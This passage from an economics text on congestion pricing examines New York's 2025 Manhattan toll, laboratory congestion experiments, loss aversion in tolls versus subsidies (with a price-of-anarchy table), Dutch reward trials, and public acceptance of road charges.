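A charge that applies to everybody can show what happens once travel times change and people adjust again. Since January 2025, drivers of passenger vehicles have paid $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day and $2.25 at night. Two highways along the edge of this zone are exempt, and taxis and ride-hailing cars pay a smaller fee per trip.

In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted combination of other large US cities. They estimate that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11%. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, which fits the idea of an equilibrium, because some people who had stopped driving probably came back as driving became faster.

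Traffic also got faster on many roads without a charge. Speeds rose by 6.4% on roads where at least 80% of drivers were going to or from the zone, and by 1% to 1.5% on highways and main roads where fewer than 20% were. These results suggest that the fall in trips to the zone mattered more than any detours around it. Before the launch, most economists in one survey weren't sure whether traffic just outside the zone would increase.

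Drivers who pay nothing receive most of the total benefit because they make far more trips. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), Cook and colleagues estimated that drivers as a group gained at least $14.3 million a week, even without getting any of the revenue back. In Pigou's network, by contrast, the marginal-cost toll leaves drivers exactly as well off as before unless they receive a refund. Cook and colleagues think that travel times on New York's roads rise steeply with traffic, so removing a few cars saves a lot of time, unlike in Bangalore.

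The fall in traffic has lasted. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports 3.4% fewer vehicles entering on weekdays from March to mid-September 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2%. Other measures of speed are less clear. Yellow taxis slowed to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in the city's open records, while state figures show speeds rising by 4% in 2025. Neither measure isolates the effect of the charge, because streets can slow for other reasons and still be faster than they would have been without it.

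The charge seems to have had little effect on timing. In *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing*, Pandit (2025) looked for changes in visits around the times when the price changes. Pandit found a significant shift of 5.75% at 5 a.m. on weekdays, when the daytime price begins, and none at the other boundaries. One significant result among several tests is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest the bunching around every price change that simple bottleneck models predict.

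New York's experience doesn't show how well a subsidy would have worked, since nobody received one. Paying people to use roads outside the zone could have attracted extra trips, and paying people not to enter the zone would have required an estimate of how often each of them would have entered without the payment.

### Congestion in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can observe whether people reach an equilibrium and can calculate the best possible outcome exactly. In *The Power of Weak Incentives*, Lopez had groups of 14 people choose 30 times between driving on a shared road and not driving. Each player had a private value for the trip and for their time.

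Without prices, the groups were 66% as efficient as they were under an ideal fixed price set by a planner who knew how much each player valued their time. In another version, players reported these values themselves, and the price depended on the reports and on the traffic. Players gained nothing by reporting truthfully, but the groups still reached 95% of the efficiency they had under the ideal price. People apparently learned to respond to the price within a few dozen rounds, and their reports were accurate enough on average to replace the planner's knowledge.

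One group with randomly drawn values reached only 72% of the best possible outcome. Lopez attributes this to four players, each too important for the group to behave like a large market. The models of large users predict the same problem.

Players in Lopez's game choose whether to travel, not which road to take. For route choice, Lopez cites experiments by Schneider and Weimann (2004), Selten and colleagues (2007) and Hartman (2012). Some versions of Lopez's experiment returned the revenue to the players, but none used only rewards, so the experiment can't show whether a reward would have worked as well as a price.

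### Does a loss count for more than a gain?

Psychologists have often found that people care more about losing a sum of money than about gaining the same sum, a tendency called loss aversion. If that is true of drivers, a $5 toll affects them more than a $5 subsidy, and rescaling a toll into a subsidy no longer produces the same traffic.

Suppose that all drivers have sensitivity 1 to money gained and μ to money lost. A toll τ then adds μτ to the perceived cost of a road. In Pigou's network with μ = 2, a toll of x/2 on road 1 splits the traffic evenly, whereas a subsidy on road 2 must still be 1/2 to achieve the same split.

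Loss aversion can reverse the advantage that subsidies have under a shared cap. A toll capped at β works like one capped at μβ without loss aversion, while a subsidy capped at β is equivalent to a toll capped at β/(1 − β). For affine latencies, the toll is therefore better whenever μ is above 1/(1 − β), as long as the subsidy hasn't already removed all the waste. The table gives the price of anarchy under the best toll and the best subsidy:

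| Cap β | Toll, μ = 1 | Toll, μ = 1.5 | Toll, μ = 2 | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.254 | 1.220 | 1.190 | 1.246 |
| 0.25 | 1.164 | 1.108 | 1.067 | 1.125 |
| 0.4 | 1.099 | 1.042 | 1.010 | 1.029 |
| 0.5 | 1.067 | 1.016 | 1 | 1 |

If losses count twice as much as gains, the toll does at least as well as the subsidy at every cap. Loss aversion probably varies between people, which would make responses to tolls harder to predict. But even if the loss-aversion factor μ ranges from 1 to 2, the best marginal-cost toll keeps the price of anarchy at or below 1.010 on parallel affine roads that are all in use, so this uncertainty adds little inefficiency there.

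Whether drivers behave this way is much less clear. In *Charging versus rewarding*, Tillema, Ben-Elia and colleagues compared the money group in Zoetermeer with a Dutch survey about a per-kilometre charge that was higher at rush hour. The amounts were similar, at about €5 per trip. Rewards moved about 37% of car trips out of rush hour, while survey respondents said they would change 15% of theirs in response to the charge. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what loss aversion predicts, and Tillema and colleagues cautiously conclude that rewards are more effective.

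The comparison supports only weak conclusions because the rewards and the charge were tested under different conditions. The rewards were real and went to volunteers, many of whom had flexible hours. The charge was hypothetical and also applied outside the rush, so travellers had less reason to change when they travelled. Respondents reacted least to the middle of the three charge levels, so they may not have thought hard about the amounts.

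Participants in the smartphone group used the phone during the trial and had to return it if they didn't avoid the rush often enough, so failing meant losing something they already had. Ben-Elia and Ettema suggest that this may have motivated them. But the phone was worth about €500, or €20 for each working day of the five weeks in which they could earn it, and its effect was similar to that of €3 a day in cash. This doesn't rule out loss aversion, because participants chose their own type of reward and may have valued the phone at far less than its price. It does suggest that giving people a reward in advance doesn't guarantee a strong response.

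Kreindler used loss aversion but did not test it. Surveyors told participants that the money in the prepaid account was theirs and described the charges as losses. If they had described the same money as a bonus for avoiding the charged times and places, the experiment would have been a reward scheme with identical payments. Comparing the two descriptions would have tested loss aversion directly, but all the charged participants heard the same one.

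Ben-Elia and Ettema cite an experiment by Hjorth and Fosgerau (2008) in which people were loss-averse about both money and travel time, and more so about time. A commuter who leaves home earlier for a reward loses a familiar schedule to gain money. Under a charge, the same commuter loses either money or the familiar schedule. This is another reason to expect charges to work better, and it could explain why people with flexible schedules respond more readily to rewards.

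### What the public accepts

Rewards have an obvious political advantage. In Zoetermeer, 88% of participants said they would take part again. But only about 60% thought rewards were a good way to encourage people to change their behaviour, a modest figure for people who had just received them. Neither figure measures support among the taxpayers who would fund a permanent scheme.

Plans for charges have often failed before they were tried. In 2007 the Dutch government decided on a nationwide charge per kilometre, which models predicted would reduce the time lost in congestion by about 40%. A new government shelved the plan in 2010, and Tillema and colleagues list low public acceptance and high costs among the reasons. They cite research suggesting that many drivers see themselves as victims of congestion rather than a cause of it, and don't believe that a charge would reduce it.

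New York took decades to introduce its charge. William Vickrey first proposed one for Manhattan in the 1950s, and later plans failed in 1977, 1987 and 2008. The state authorised the current scheme in 2019, paused it in June 2024, and revived it that November at $9 instead of the $15 the transport authority's board had approved.

Loss aversion would make this resistance harder to overcome with refunds. With μ = 2, a toll of 1/4 on road 1 of Pigou's network is enough to produce the optimal flow, but drivers feel it as a cost of 1/2. The planner collects only 1/8 per driver on average. If every driver gets this back and counts it as an ordinary gain, each driver's perceived cost falls from 1 to 7/8, whereas it would fall to 3/4 without loss aversion.

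Public opinion of a charge can improve once people experience it. Cook and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found voters viewed New York's charge more favourably after it began. One attributes this to the difficulty of predicting how much traffic would change when everyone faced the charge.
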